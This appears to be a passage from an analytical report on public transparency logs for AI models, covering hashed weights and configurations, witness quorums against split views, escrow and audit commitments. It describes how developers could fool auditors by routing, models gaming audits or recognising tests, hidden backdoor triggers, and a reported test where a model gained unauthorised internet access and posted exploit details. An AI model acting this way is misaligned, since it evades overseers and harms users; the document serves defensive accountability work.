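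Forethought wants companies to publish "system specs" that describe how the whole deployed system behaves, in addition to "model specs" that describe the aims of training. It also wants companies to promise not to use undisclosed interventions, so that an employee who found one could report a broken promise. Forethought concedes that such promises offer rather weak protection and would like outside verification to follow.

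A logged hash of the serving configuration would help an auditor with access to the configuration check it against the published spec, because the developer could not later produce a different configuration and claim that it had been in use. This works only if the hash covers everything that can alter an answer. If a routing rule degrades answers for every account on a certain list, and the list is in a file outside the manifest, the developer could add a name without changing the logged hash. The entry would contain only a hash of such files, because publishing them could help attackers evade the classifiers or reveal customers' names.

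### The entry field by field

An entry for a model called Example-3 might look like this, again with invented values:

```
developer:              Example AI, with its signature
public model name:      Example-3
weights hash:           7be2...  (SHA-256, file manifest)
serving configuration:  40fd...
audit report:           c9a1...
in service:             from 2 March 2027
predecessor:            entry 118
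```

| Field | Deception it can expose |
|---|---|
| Developer | An insider or impostor releases B in the company's name, or the company later disowns a release |
| Public model name | The developer gives two checkpoints the same name |
| Weights hash | After an accident, the developer hands investigators other weights than those it logged |
| Serving configuration hash | The developer keeps the audited weights but changes the answers with a prompt, classifier or adapter |
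| Audit report hash | The developer presents a report on A as a report on B, or edits the report afterwards |
| Dates of service | The developer puts B into service before the audit is complete, or claims that A was running on a day when users got B |
| Predecessor | The developer omits a logged version from its account of the product's history |

Some of these deceptions come to light only if someone has other evidence, such as a copy of the weights from a server.

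The name must be the one people see or type. In the Maverick case, Meta would have had to log the name shown on LMArena along with the model's hash, and anyone could then have compared that hash with the hash of the downloadable files.

The serving configuration needs its own manifest, with the hash of each prompt, classifier, adapter and routing rule, because names are not enough here either. Anthropic describes Fable 5's fallback in its apps as the most recent Claude Opus model, so the fallback changes whenever Anthropic releases another Opus, even if the rule's wording stays the same. The manifest would also have to contain the hash of the fallback model.

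One product may also need several configuration hashes. In its safety tests, Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website. Businesses that use the model through the API write their own system prompts, so they may get the same weights without the correction. An audit of the website would not show how safe the model is in their applications.

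The audit report is harder to fit into an entry, because good testing often involves checkpoints that users never get. For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave the experts who tested for biological and chemical dangers an earlier version without refusal training. This makes sense, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Anthropic did not directly compare that version with the final one, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. Outside testers also received various versions.

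Requiring the tested hash to match the served hash would therefore exclude some of the most useful tests. The report could instead give the hash of the tested checkpoint and configuration next to each result. Readers would then know which results concern the model in service and which depend on the developer's judgement that two versions are alike. Anthropic made such a judgement at the launch when it wrote that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model was the same. That is plausible for tendencies that come from training, but less so for behaviour that the safeguards can change.

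Logging a hash of the report also lets people verify its original wording. Anthropic revised its system card on 11 June and again on 25 June, when it changed the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. It listed both revisions openly, but the wording of the hidden safeguard is still easy to find mainly because Willison and others had copied it. If a log had held the hash of the first edition, anyone with that file could prove it was genuine. Somebody would still have to keep a copy, because a hash does not preserve the text.

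Nobody can edit an old entry, so the developer has to record the end of a period of service in a new one. The log's timestamps limit backdating, because readers can see whether a developer logged a model after its claimed start date. Service should begin with the first real user, which may be well before the launch. Anthropic, for example, analysed 40,000 conversations per model on claude.ai, and as many in its coding tool, from comparisons it ran before deployment.

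The predecessor field lets a reader trace a model back from its newest entry through the earlier versions logged under the same name. If two entries list the same predecessor, the reader can ask why the version history splits. The field cannot reveal a checkpoint that the developer never logged.

### How often to log

If developers logged every change, people would soon give up reading the log. Ten products that each changed once a day would produce 3,650 entries a year, which software could easily store and search but people would struggle to judge. A domain owner can have a program look for unexpected certificates under its name, but a new configuration hash doesn't show whether the developer corrected a typo in a prompt or switched off the biology classifier, so someone with access to the files has to examine the change.

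Logging only named releases would keep the list short but miss changes that matter. Fable 5's hidden safeguard was introduced and removed within days under the same name, so a log of releases would have had one entry for the whole period. Anthropic also said at launch that it would keep improving the precision of its classifiers, which means the product will change further without getting a new name.

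Spoczynski and colleagues face a similar choice about how often to verify a model's production. Continuously checking every component gives the most security but takes a lot of computing, so they suggest full checks at critical stages and lighter ones in between. A model log could use the same compromise to save readers' attention.

A developer would make a full entry whenever it changed the weights or made certain configuration changes. These could include adding or removing a classifier, replacing the fallback model, or introducing any intervention that users cannot see. All smaller changes would go into one daily entry containing the root of a Merkle tree, with a leaf for each configuration that served anyone that day. The tree would have to cover the whole day, because a midnight snapshot would miss a swap that lasted one afternoon. Configurations that served a tiny share of traffic would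 also need leaves, or the log would miss an intervention on the scale of Fable 5's 0.03%.

Most people could ignore the daily entries until something went wrong. If a model gave a harmful answer, an investigator could ask for the configuration behind it, and the developer would have to supply the files and an inclusion proof for that day's root. The developer would still decide which changes were small enough for the daily entry, and might misclassify a larger one on purpose. If the tree included the changed configuration, the investigator could prove what the change was and when the developer had treated it as minor. A developer that had left the configuration out could not produce a valid proof for it, but could supply a different configuration from the same day and claim it had produced the answer.

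## Split views and the witnesses that prevent them

An operator who keeps two lists from the start, and only ever shows each person one of them, can pass every consistency check. Engineers call this a split view. The Go package documentation site, pkg.go.dev, describes how it would work for software, with the operator showing users a list that includes malware and showing the people who check the software a list with only good builds.

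In the A/B case, the operator keeps two copies of the eight-entry log that differ only in e3 (the roots are invented and shortened):

```
Auditors' copy:  e3 = Example-3, hash of A    signed: size 8, root a41c...
Users' copy:     e3 = Example-3, hash of B    signed: size 8, root 93fe...
```

The inclusion proof for the third entry consists of h4, h12 and h5678, none of which depends on e3, so auditors and users receive the same three hashes. The auditors combine them with the entry for A and get a41c, while the users combine them with the entry for B and get 93fe. Each result matches a root the operator has signed.

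Later consistency proofs also succeed, as long as the operator extends each copy separately. The operator can never merge the two copies, because every later root depends on e3. It must therefore keep track of who sees which copy for as long as the log exists. If it mistakenly gives a user the auditors' tree head even once, it can't supply a consistency proof linking that head to the one the user already has.

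The operator needs this trick only if users can find out which weights they are getting. If they can't, the developer could log A for everyone and serve B.

Two signed tree heads of the same size with different roots prove a serious failure. Anyone can check both signatures, and the operator can blame only a stolen key or a serious software fault. Heads of different sizes are weaker evidence, because checking them requires a consistency proof from the operator, who can stall by claiming an outage. In either case, someone must first have both heads. In a split view, auditors have one and users have the other, and each group's own checks pass.

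### Gossip, several logs and full copies

RFC 6962, which specifies Certificate Transparency, told clients to compare tree heads with each other, a practice called gossip, but left the method to a later document. The IETF drafted that document but never finished it.

Gossip is hard to arrange because the tree heads have to travel between people the operator wants to keep apart. In the DigiNotar attack, whoever intercepted the traffic also controlled the victims' connections and could have blocked any message carrying a tree head. For a model log, it would be easier for auditors to print the signed tree head in their report, so that any reader could compare it with their own. This would catch a split view only if some users who got the false copy made the comparison.

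Chrome instead relies on several logs. It requires receipts from at least two operators, so one dishonest operator can't hide a certificate from the public. The same rule for models would require B to be in two operators' logs. Auditors would find B if either operator were honest, so a developer would have to corrupt both to hide it.

The rule works only if the software counts operators correctly. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834*, a notice from Croatia's national computer security team, describes a counting error in sigstore-go, a library for checking Sigstore signatures. Users could require proof from two or more logs, but the library sometimes counted entries instead of logs, so one compromised log could meet the requirement alone. Version 1.2.0 fixed the error. Even with correct counting, requiring both of Sigstore's public logs, old and new, would add little because Sigstore operates both.

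Another defence is a mirror, a full copy of the log that an outsider keeps and publishes. Anyone with a signed tree head can compare its root with the mirror's root at the same tree size. Few people can mirror certificate logs because they are so large. A model log with ten new entries a day would grow by less than 4 megabytes a year at a kilobyte per entry, so hundreds of people could keep a copy.

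But the operator can give the mirror the same copy it gives auditors, and users would have to ask the mirror to learn that theirs is different. The mirror also has to be online when they ask, and they have to trust its answer. Monitors already hold complete copies of the certificate logs, yet browsers don't consult them before accepting a certificate.

### What a witness does

Witnesses compare tree heads before anyone relies on them. A witness is an independent party that countersigns a tree head only if it extends the last one the witness signed.

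1. The operator adds new entries, signs the new tree head and sends it to the witness with a consistency proof from the last head that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof.
3. If both are valid, the witness adds its own dated signature and stores the new head in place of the old one.
4. The operator attaches the witness's signature to the head it gives to users and auditors, whose software accepts the head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

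A witness that has signed the auditors' head, with root a41c, will refuse to sign the users' head, because no consistency proof can link two trees of the same size with different roots. The operator has to find other witnesses for the second copy. Users and auditors don't need to contact each other or the witnesses, since they can check the signatures offline. Sigsum, an open-source log project with built-in witnessing, calls this a proactive form of gossip.

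A witness needs few computing resources because it stores only one tree head per log. IPng Networks, a network company that runs witnesses as a courtesy to log developers, has tested one of them with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. Using witnesses also adds little work or delay for the log's operator. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added witnesses to a small demonstration service that looks up people's encryption keys by email address. The change took 43 new lines of code and delayed each new tree head by less than a second.

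Witnesses don't evaluate the contents of log entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness couldn't tell whether the logged firmware was legitimate. A witness would likewise sign the head of a log that listed a dangerous model or a hash that matched no model.

An operator can also try to hide B by showing auditors an old tree head. Suppose it logs B this morning as the ninth entry, collects every witness's signature, and gives the auditors yesterday's head of size eight. There is only one list, but the auditors see an old version of it. Valsorda's service originally had this gap. His remedy is to check the dates on the witnesses' signatures, which takes about 15 more lines of code. The service publishes a fresh head every day, even without new entries, so an auditor could reject any head more than two days old. Once honest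 witnesses have signed the head of size nine, they will not re-sign the head of size eight with a new date.

### How many signatures to require

One honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, but users can't be sure that any particular witness is honest. A log therefore uses several witnesses, and software accepts a tree head if a required number of them, called a quorum, have signed it.

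Suppose there are n witnesses and a head needs k signatures. For a split view, the operator needs k signatures on the auditors' head and k on the users' head, or 2k in total. There are only n witnesses, so if 2k is more than n, some of them must have signed both:

witnesses who signed both heads ≥ 2k − n

If a head needs signatures from k of n witnesses, at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both conflicting heads to create a split view. An honest witness never signs both, so the split view fails if fewer than 2k − n witnesses are dishonest.

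With ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, any two quorums share at least 2 × 7 − 10 = 4 witnesses. If three witnesses are dishonest, they can sign both heads, but each head still needs four honest signatures. Honest witnesses sign only one of the two heads, so this would take eight of them, and there are only seven. If four witnesses are dishonest, each head needs only three honest signatures, and the six honest witnesses are enough for the operator to get both heads signed.

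The log can also keep working while three of the ten witnesses are offline, because the other seven still form a quorum. Raising the quorum lets the log tolerate more dishonest witnesses but fewer offline ones.

| Signatures required | Smallest overlap, 2k − n | Dishonest witnesses it withstands | Witnesses that may be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0 | Fails even if all are honest | 5 |
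| 6 of 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 of 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A witness outage delays new entries but doesn't affect proofs that users already have, because those already contain the witnesses' signatures. If four of the ten witnesses were offline when a developer urgently needed to replace a faulty model, the developer would have to wait or release the new model without a valid proof. People who set the rule will therefore be tempted to lower k.

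Valsorda describes a looser arrangement, in which users' software accepts a list signed by any three of ten witnesses. Two groups of three need not overlap, so the operator could show users one list and monitors another without corrupting any witness. To prevent this, the operator must regularly show monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten. At least one witness must then have signed for both audiences (3 + 8 − 10 = 1), but if that witness is dishonest, the split can still work. If monitors insisted on all ten signatures, the overlap would be three, and the arrangement would withstand two dishonest witnesses.

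The formula also assumes that the witnesses are independent of the operator. Valsorda's service requires signatures from two of three witnesses, which belong to TrustFabric (the Google team that maintains Google's certificate logs), the VPN company Mullvad, and Valsorda's own organisation, Geomys, which also runs the log. If Geomys were dishonest, it could send one copy of the log to Google's witness and a conflicting copy to Mullvad's, then sign both with its own. Each copy would have the two signatures users require, even though both outside witnesses had behaved honestly. This matters little in a demonstration, but a developer that served as a witness to its own model log would create the same weakness.

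### Sigsum and the witness networks in 2026

Sigsum logs are designed around witnesses. A program's publisher signs its hash and submits it to a Sigsum log, which returns a proof containing the witnesses' signatures. Users' software accepts the release only with this proof. Monitors can alert the owner of a signing key to signatures the owner didn't make. Projects that use Sigsum include the encryption program age and GNU inetutils, a collection of network tools.

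A Sigsum policy specifies which logs and witnesses a user trusts and how many signatures to require. Users used to copy the policy into a file by hand. Version 0.13.0 of Sigsum's tools included the first built-in policy to use production logs and witnesses instead of test ones. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) lists two logs in that policy as of February, run by Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad, and three witnesses, run by the same two companies and Tillitis. All three companies have the same parent, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness. One decision at the parent company could compromise every witness, so a quorum of these witnesses gives less protection than a quorum of independent ones. Rudberg expects later policies to add witnesses with other owners.

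A model log could use Sigsum, but Sigsum entries have no fields for the product name, audit report or dates of service. Each entry consists of a hash, a signature and the hash of the signer's key, partly to prevent people from filling the log with unwanted content. The developer would log a hash of the full entry and publish the text elsewhere. If it didn't publish the text, monitors would still see that its key had signed something and could ask what it was.

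Other operators offer witnesses to any log that applies. The Witness Network keeps open lists of logs, and participating witnesses add the listed logs automatically. Valsorda submitted three lines of text to the network's testing list, and several witnesses began to accept his log.

Most of these public witnesses are still for testing. According to Transparency.dev, Google's TrustFabric team runs a development witness and a staging witness (a trial version meant to behave much like the finished service) and is still preparing one for production. IPng also has testing and staging witnesses, but no launch date for its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that no one is paged when it fails.

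TrustFabric has also tried dedicated hardware. In an earlier network, OmniWitness, volunteers ran witness software themselves, but their software and lists of logs were difficult to keep up to date. TrustFabric then built the ArmoredWitness, a small device with open-source hardware and software, and placed 15 of them with custodians around the world. This protects against the failure of any one site, but Transparency.dev counts the whole network as one "reputational unit" because TrustFabric operates it, so anyone setting a quorum should count these devices as one witness.

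Sigstore's log is particularly relevant because developers already use it to sign models. OmniWitness has followed this log, so outsiders have at times checked that entries were only added, never changed or removed. But this protects someone verifying a model only if their software requires the witnesses' signatures. In *Rekor v2 GA*, its announcement of a new version of the log, Sigstore promised to build in witnessing "soon".

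In its report for the first quarter, Sigstore (2026) said that development of the new version was finished and that it planned to make this version the default within months, but it did not mention witnessing. Sigstore has since decided to keep the old version as the default for the foreseeable future. The move to signatures that resist quantum computers will also require software changes, and Sigstore wants to avoid making users change their software twice. Anyone can choose the new version, but Sigstore has not reported in these updates that its built-in witnessing has started. People who check a model against the default log therefore still largely have to trust Sigstore to show everyone the same list.

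### One honest log, two models in service

A developer can give auditors and users different models without splitting the log. Suppose the developer logs model A under the name Example-3 on 2 March and model B under the same name on 9 March. Everyone sees both entries in the same order, and all ten witnesses sign every tree head. The developer then sends requests from the auditors' accounts to servers that run A, and all other requests to servers that run B.

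The log is consistent here, even though the service answers auditors from A and users from B. Both models are in the log, so an auditor or user who somehow learned which one had answered them would find it there. The witnesses would have no reason to refuse a signature, since they have no information about which accounts go to which servers.

Routing is also easier than a split view, so a developer set on deceiving its auditors would choose it. With a quorum of seven out of ten, a split requires four corrupt witnesses outside the company, any of whom might reveal it, while routing requires only a rule on servers that the developer already controls.

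Witnesses still make the deception riskier, because if users' software accepts only a logged hash, the developer can't hide B's entry from the auditors. Auditors can see that B exists, when it went into service and whether it has an audit report. They may struggle to prove wrongdoing, because developers have ordinary reasons to run two versions at once. A company might send 5% of requests to a new model for a week before switching everyone over. The log's rules could forbid overlapping dates of service under one name, so that a developer that ran both models would have signed a false statement. Someone would still need evidence from the servers or the models' answers to expose it.

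### Who could witness a model log

A witness needs a server, a signing key and people who will maintain both for years. It doesn't need access to the weights or any knowledge of AI. Universities, digital-rights groups, government AI institutes and the existing witness operators could all serve as witnesses, and a log with a few entries a day would add almost nothing to their work.

Independence among witnesses is harder to obtain than computing power. Separate companies can have the same owner, as the three Sigsum witnesses show. Witnesses in one country may all be subject to the same secret court order, and witnesses on one cloud service depend on the same host. If one party could compromise four of the ten witnesses with a single decision, the quorum of seven offers no protection against that party. Google's witnesses would be useful for other developers' logs, but they would not count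 as outsiders for the log of Google's own models.

Rival developers would make motivated witnesses because they would gain from exposing a competitor, but they might also gain from delaying one. If seven of the ten witnesses must sign each new entry, any four can block it by refusing, so it would be wise to give rivals at most three places.

If the witnesses are independent, the developer can reasonably run the log itself. Valsorda notes that in newer systems the party that writes the entries usually also runs the log, as Google does with the Go checksum database. WhatsApp, by contrast, relies on one outside log operator for its AI system. A developer that runs its own log can't show two versions of it without corrupting enough witnesses, but it can take the log offline. The witnesses would then have only the last tree head, which proves that a particular list existed without revealing what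 it contained. A model log therefore also needs mirrors to preserve the entries.

The developer must also not control the policy that users' software applies. Sigsum tries to keep each named policy's meaning fixed, but Rudberg points out that a policy file installed on a user's computer overrides a built-in policy of the same name. If the developer's own app checked the log, the developer could send selected users a version that accepted a tree head with no outside signatures. The check is more reliable in software from someone else, such as a browser.

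Some software can check an ordinary signature but can't apply a policy. For such software, Sigsum has released a program that runs on a small hardware security key and signs data only if the data is already in a log that satisfies a given policy. The signing key is tied to both the device and the policy. A developer could sign its releases with the device, and software that accepted only that signing key would indirectly enforce the witness rule. Users would need some assurance that the key came from such a device, because the signature looks like any other.

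## What a published hash can and cannot show when the weights are secret

Once independent witnesses have signed the log, everyone can see the same entry for Example-3, with the weights hash 7be2. Anyone can check the hash against the files if Example-3 is an open model, but only the developer can if the weights are secret.

European rules already treat models distributed as files differently from those offered as a service. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, includes a form for documenting each model. Under "model authenticity", it suggests a secure hash if the company distributes the files, or a web address if it offers a service. A web address identifies the service but not the weights it runs. Companies keep each version of the form for ten years after the model's launch,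 and the authorities see this part only on request, so the authorities depend on the company's own archive. The Code asks companies to protect these records from unintended alterations. A public log would also expose deliberate ones.

### What the number still achieves

A cryptographic commitment is binding (its owner can't change the secret) and hiding (nobody else can read it). Binding is useful even if the owner doesn't reveal the secret for years. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing closed models, the provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model at deployment so that auditors can later demand proofs about individual answers.

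Suppose the developer logs 7be2 in March 2027, and two years later a court investigates an accident involving Example-3. Because of the log, the developer has to produce files that hash to 7be2, so it can't train a more cautious version and hand that over instead.

| Event | What someone can compare with the log | What the developer might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | The hash of the leaked files | They come from an experiment that we never released |
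| Lawsuit | The hash of the files that the developer hands over | We deleted the original weights |
| Inspection | The hash of the files on a server | That server never answered customers |
| Whistleblower | A hash that an employee copied from a server | The employee made it up |

A match is therefore stronger evidence than a mismatch. Leaked files that hash to 7be2 are the logged model, but if the hash differs, someone still has to show that the files came from a server that was answering customers. The excuse that the weights were deleted needs a separate rule, such as a duty to keep them for as long as the Code requires companies to keep the paperwork.

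An employee who suspects that the weights were swapped could give an inspector a 64-character hash instead of smuggling out terabytes of weights. The inspector would then know which file to look for, though the hash would prove little by itself.

### Salts for short secrets

The hash of a large model's weights is safe to publish because nobody can guess the weights. Suppose a rival knew every weight except ten, each stored in 16 bits, and couldn't predict those ten. It would have 2^160 combinations to try, or about 1.5 × 10^48, which would take roughly 5 × 10^28 years at a trillion guesses a second.

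A system prompt is much easier to guess than a model's weights. A rival may have last month's prompt from a leak and suspect that the developer has since added a sentence forbidding some topic. It can hash the old prompt with that sentence for each of 10,000 topics in about a second on a laptop, and a match reveals the new prompt. A classifier's threshold with two decimal places is even easier to guess because it has only about a hundred possible values.

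The remedy is a salt, the random number r in the commitment formula. If r is 256 bits long, the rival cannot feasibly guess both r and the prompt.

Each file in the serving configuration needs its own salt. The developer can then reveal one prompt and its salt to a court without exposing the other files to guessing. If all the files shared one salt, the court's experts could use it to test guesses about the rest.

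Salting the weights as well would do more harm than good. Someone who obtained a leaked copy could check it against the log only if the salt had leaked too. An unsalted hash also lets outsiders see that two products run on the same weights, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do. It could reveal that a supposedly new model is an open model under another name, although the developer could prevent this by changing a single weight.

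Salts also let a dishonest developer prevent verification of an embarrassing prompt by claiming to have lost its salt. Without the salt, nobody can check whether the prompt the developer produces is the original. The log's rules could require developers to give a copy of every salt to an outside party, or could treat a lost salt as a breach.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, over 99% of the security flaws the model had found were still unpatched. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company published commitments to the details it withheld and promised to release those details once patches were in place.

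The same method would work for redacted documents. In the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic redacted some text that might reveal trade secrets or help people misuse the model, but showed it to an internal review team. If the company later published a redacted passage, a salted commitment to it would let readers confirm that nobody had changed it in the meantime. Without the salt, readers could recover a redacted figure by trying every likely value.

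### What an entry gives away

Even if the hashes revealed nothing about the weights, rivals could learn a good deal from a developer's entries. The dates would show how often the developer replaces its weights, and the predecessor field would show which products descend from which. The number of entries under one name would show how many variants the developer was running. Three configuration changes in one night would suggest that something had gone wrong.

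An entry made before launch could also reveal the product early. The developer could avoid this by logging a salted commitment to the name, then revealing the name and salt on launch day. For smaller changes, it could publish its daily entry whether or not anything had changed, so that the entry's existence wouldn't indicate a change.

The daily entry's Merkle tree also leaks some information about the number of configurations, because anyone who receives an inclusion proof can count its hashes. In a full tree, three hashes mean eight configurations. The developer could hide the real number by padding the tree with random dummy leaves.

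Unlike some proof systems, a hash reveals nothing about how the model is built. The system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) keeps the weights and training data secret but discloses the architecture, and *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) acknowledges a similar leak.

Most of what a log reveals about a product would become public at launch anyway, so developers have more reason to object to logging models they haven't announced.

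### Opening the commitment

The simplest way to check 7be2 is for an auditor to visit the developer and recompute it. The auditor should use their own computer, because a program on the developer's machine could print 7be2 whatever the files contained. They also need to load the model they test from the same copy that they hash, or the developer could let them hash A and test B. If everything matches, the auditor signs the log entry next to the developer's signature, and readers no longer have to rely on the developer alone for the claim that the hash belongs to the tested model.

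*MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) describes how a regulator could check a model without seeing its weights. The provider and the regulator run a joint computation that checks whether the model meets some requirement, such as fairness, and whether the published commitment belongs to that model. The regulator then signs the commitment, and users can check this signature before relying on a prediction.

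Neither version shows what the developer loads onto its servers after the auditor leaves. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a trust to manage training data. Under this proposal, the company that rents computers to the developer would receive the hash of the final weights and check it when the developer set up its service. If the developer runs its own data centres, there is no such company to do the check. The paper also concedes that a trust can do little to verify the deployed model if only the developer has the final weights.

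Escrow solves part of this by having a third party hold a copy of the weights and release it, or let investigators test it, under conditions set in advance. The copy survives if the developer goes bankrupt or deletes its own. The third party has to compute the hash on arrival, before anyone encrypts the files. Otherwise the developer could deposit encrypted junk, and nobody would discover it until the copy was needed. The deposit should also include the serving configuration and software.

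The obvious objection is that a second copy of valuable and possibly dangerous weights gives thieves a second target. The depositary could encrypt its copy and divide the key among five organisations so that any three could unlock it together. This would make theft harder, but someone would still have handled the unencrypted weights on the day of deposit.

The developer could also publish the weights after some years. Anyone could then check them against the published hash, and researchers could test the old model with methods that didn't exist when auditors examined it. But people who want to misuse the model would also get the weights, and nobody could take them back.

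### A three-step proposal from August 2026

A proposal published in August 2026 combines these ideas. According to the proposal, a developer can publish a safety case and invite outside auditors, but no outsider can confirm that the auditors tested the system people use or that the published transcript is complete. It compares models with operating systems, which are often proprietary too but increasingly come with reproducible builds and a list of components with a hash for each. Two copies of an operating system with the same list have the same content, whereas "Model 4.5" may be a different model tomorrow than it is today.

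The proposal has three steps:

1. Each deployed snapshot publishes an identity hash as part of its model ID. The developer runs the model deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same output and someone with the files can replay an answer.
2. The developer runs the tests for its system card inside a trusted execution environment. This produces a permanent record with complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and a signed statement from the hardware.
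3. The developer puts files identical to the deployed system into escrow, with a schedule for revealing them that it fixes in advance. They might become public once open models outperform the system on every risk that the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the hash and the transcripts. Until then, cryptographic proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs without revealing its weights.

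If the developer is honest, an identity hash attached to each answer would reveal when a model changes under the same name. A customer whose application started misbehaving could check whether the hash had changed. The hash has to cover the serving configuration as well as the weights, because Fable 5's hidden safeguards did not change the weights files. But the developer's software also writes the hash, so it could attach model A's hash to an answer from model B. Users of a closed model cannot check the hash themselves, as users of an operating system can, because they have no files to hash.

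The second step, recording the evaluation, addresses selective reporting within a run, because a developer couldn't cut the twenty worst answers from a complete transcript. It could still do the whole run ten times and publish only the best one. If it had to log each run before starting it, readers would see ten entries and could ask for the nine missing transcripts.

Parts of this step have already worked in practice. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026 on protected hardware that kept the weights and the test questions confidential. Many safety tests would be harder to run this way, especially those in which human experts improvise or the model uses the internet.

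Publishing complete transcripts also has drawbacks. Answers to questions about pathogens may be dangerous, and published questions are useless for the next audit if developers train on them. The public record could instead contain salted commitments to the transcripts, and only auditors would receive the text. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar record for funding agencies that use a language model to help score applications. The record links the hashes of the application, the model and the scoring rules to the signed result. Bicakci stresses that this shows which model processed which input, but not that the model made a good decision.

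The third step, the scheduled reveal, depends most on how its conditions are worded. If open models are better than the old model at everything dangerous, publishing its weights adds little risk. But a condition covering "every tracked risk" lets the developer postpone the reveal by adding a risk on which its old model still leads. The developer's newer models may also share weaknesses with the old one, so attackers could study the published weights to find ways around current safeguards. The proposal mentions the recommendation engine of the social network X, where publishing the running weights could help fraudsters and wouldn't establish which system the company had released.

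X also shows why the developer shouldn't control the schedule. In July 2026 Elon Musk promised to publish the network's entire code after a security review and have outside reviewers check that the running system matched it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, notes that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. His record with AI models is mixed. By January he had released parts of the code for Grok 1, 2 and 2.5 but had not yet kept his promise for Grok 3 (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk Opens The Black Box*). Anthropic had good reason to disclose its security flaws once they were patched, but a company that publishes its weights gives up something it could sell. A depositary required to publish on a set date unless a court stops it would be more dependable than a company's promise.

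The steps are more useful together than separately. Suppose the developer signs every answer along with the model ID, and a user saves a conversation from 2027. When the weights become public in 2031, the user can run the same prompts through A and check whether the answers match. If the developer served B instead, anyone who kept their conversations has signed evidence of it. The comparison requires the full serving configuration, any random numbers used in sampling, and hardware that reproduces the original calculations exactly. Four years is a long wait for someone harmed by B, so the main benefit would be deterrence.

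### Models that never reach the log

The proposal covers "deployed" snapshots, but some of the riskiest models may never be released publicly, and a log of public releases would omit them. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic would not release Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous capabilities, and that OpenAI planned to offer a similar model to only a few companies.

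A model can affect people outside the company without being released. Digital Watch describes a test in which Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the internet and emailed a researcher. Without being asked, it also posted details of its exploit on several public websites. Anthropic disclosed this itself, but a more secretive company might have said nothing about the model or the test.

The log's rules could require an entry before anyone outside the training team uses a model, or before the model gets tools such as a web browser. This would cover internal assistants without overwhelming readers with entries for every intermediate checkpoint. But the company could ignore the rule, and readers could not tell from the log.

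*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of AI chips from searching for undeclared ones. The search involves accounting for the computing done in known data centres and looking for hidden ones. A log can help only with checking declared uses, because it contains only what developers declare. The survey covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Turning A into B with a little extra training could take far less computing, so even a successful search for projects of that size could miss it. The paper also considers whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology but depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

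### One checkpoint, two behaviours

A developer could also deceive its auditors with a single checkpoint that behaves well during the test and badly afterwards. Every hash would still match, because the same weights would be used in both cases.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can happen when the developer knows the test questions. In its hypothetical example, an insurer wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. Its model is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. The insurer trains the tree on the auditor's test cases with the correct answers, plus many almost identical cases marked "deny". The finished tree gets the test cases right and denies nearly everything else.

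In their experiments, models built in a similar way could score over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh cases from the same source. The commitments were valid, and the provider did not need to switch models. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

Their remedy is to have the developer commit to the model first and the auditor choose the questions afterwards. A log is well suited to this, because the dated entry proves that the weights came first. The auditor can then work out how far to trust the result. If n is the number of randomly chosen questions and δ is the margin of error, the chance of a misleading result is at most

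2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 questions and a margin of two percentage points, this is about 0.0007. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 5% can accept a model that gets up to 7% of the questions wrong, and be confident that its true error rate is at most 9%.

The main experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. Random questions are also much better for measuring average accuracy than for finding rare dangers. If a model misbehaves on one request in a million, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a request.

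A hidden trigger can be far rarer than that. A developer or a malicious employee could train a model to drop its refusals when a prompt contains a particular string of characters, and no auditor would type that string by accident. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for certain training methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can feasibly detect such a trigger even with full access to the weights and training data. A model might also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test questions look different from ordinary requests.

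The log is still useful if the trigger is discovered later. Investigators with the escrowed weights could try the string and confirm that the audited version already responded to it, so the developer couldn't claim that someone had added the trigger after the audit.

The auditors may also have done a poor job. The hash of an audit report doesn't show whether they spent three weeks with the model or an afternoon, though the log entry could at least state how long they had and what access they got. Even thorough auditors can measure the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues point out that a model may verifiably score below the limit on a risk test even though no one has shown that the limit keeps people safe.

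## Tying the log to the server with hardware attestation

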